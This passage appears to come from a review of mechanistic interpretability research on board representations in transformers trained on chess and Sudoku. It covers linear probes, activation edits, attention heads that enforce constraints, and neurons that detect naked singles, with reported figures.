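Karvonen's edits show signs of this overlap. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on its square, such as "my pawn on C2". He then checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92% in the 16-layer model. But in the one example he shows, the model's other pawns also became less distinct. That could happen if the directions for "my pawn" on different squares share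 a component, as in a tensor product code, or if they overlap for lack of space.

Other chess experiments cast doubt on how much such boards matter. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested each against an opponent that tried to provoke illegal moves. One version of the opponent always chose the legal move that made a linear probe misread the board most badly. If the models relied on the board that the probe reads, this strategy should have caused many illegal replies. But in all 12 models trained on random games, it caused fewer than random play did. For the model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, the strategy provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random play. They conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most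 of the models.

The disagreement with Karvonen may be smaller than it looks, because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. When Karvonen edited a single layer of his 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal if he edited the best layer, near the middle of the network. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41% without any edit. As in the Othello models, a probe on the last layer can probably read a board that no longer affects the move.

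### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In Othello and chess, probes can read the board one square at a time, but a Sudoku model seems to organise its board differently. A Sudoku player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions and probed its stream after it had received all the clues but before it had filled in any cells.

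| What the linear probes predict | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 80% |
| Which digits could still go in a cell | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already in a row, column or box | 100% |

The cosine similarities between the directions suggest that the last type of fact is the most basic. If the direction for "5 could go in this cell" is the sum of three perpendicular directions, one each for the cell's row, column and box, then the directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one of these, 2/3 when they share two, and zero when they share none. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and nearly zero in the middle of the network.

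This is better evidence of shared parts than a compressed probe gives, because the probes were trained separately and nothing forced their directions to line up. The model also uses these directions. When the researchers overwrote the three relevant directions to indicate that a digit was already present, the model changed its preferred move on 99% of the boards.

The model may still represent single cells. The probes' accuracy of 80% is far above chance, and they read only one position in the sequence. The residual streams at the clues may hold the exact contents of each cell, where attention heads can read them.

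### Are the constraint checkers neurons?

Attention heads enforce the rules in the Sudoku model. Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box or to a group of neighbouring rows or columns. The heads that Kniazev and Fijalkow examined lower the scores of digits already present in those areas and raise the scores of missing ones. Some heads cover several groups, and several heads can cover the same group.

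To test these heads, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured how the scores of illegal placements changed in the group the head covers and in another group of the same kind.

| Group the head covers | Change in its own group | Change in another group |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
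| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Ablating a head made illegal placements more plausible only where that head would have suppressed them. The researchers tested only three heads this way.

The same model does have single neurons with a clear function, but it is a different one. These neurons respond to what Sudoku players call naked singles, cells where only one digit can still go. For each neuron in the last MLP block, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared its average activation when a given cell was a naked single with its average when the cell had more candidates. A small set of 91 neurons stood out. They cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

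They tested these neurons on 1,000 boards with more than one naked single. On each board, they took the neuron (or pair) for the cell the model was about to fill and replaced its activation with its average. The score of the correct move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the scores of the other naked singles rose by 0.66.

This is close to what the single-neuron hypothesis predicts, but the neuron encodes that the cell has one candidate left, not which digit it is. It raises the scores of all nine digits in the cell by about the same amount. The correct digit gets the highest score because earlier layers have already ranked it first, which they do in 98.8% of cases.

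Removing a pattern neuron from Othello-GPT has a much weaker effect, about 1.5 percentage points on average. This may be partly because the Sudoku neurons are in the last block, so no later layer can make up for their loss. Othello-GPT was also trained with dropout, which may have made it more redundant, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their Sudoku model without it.
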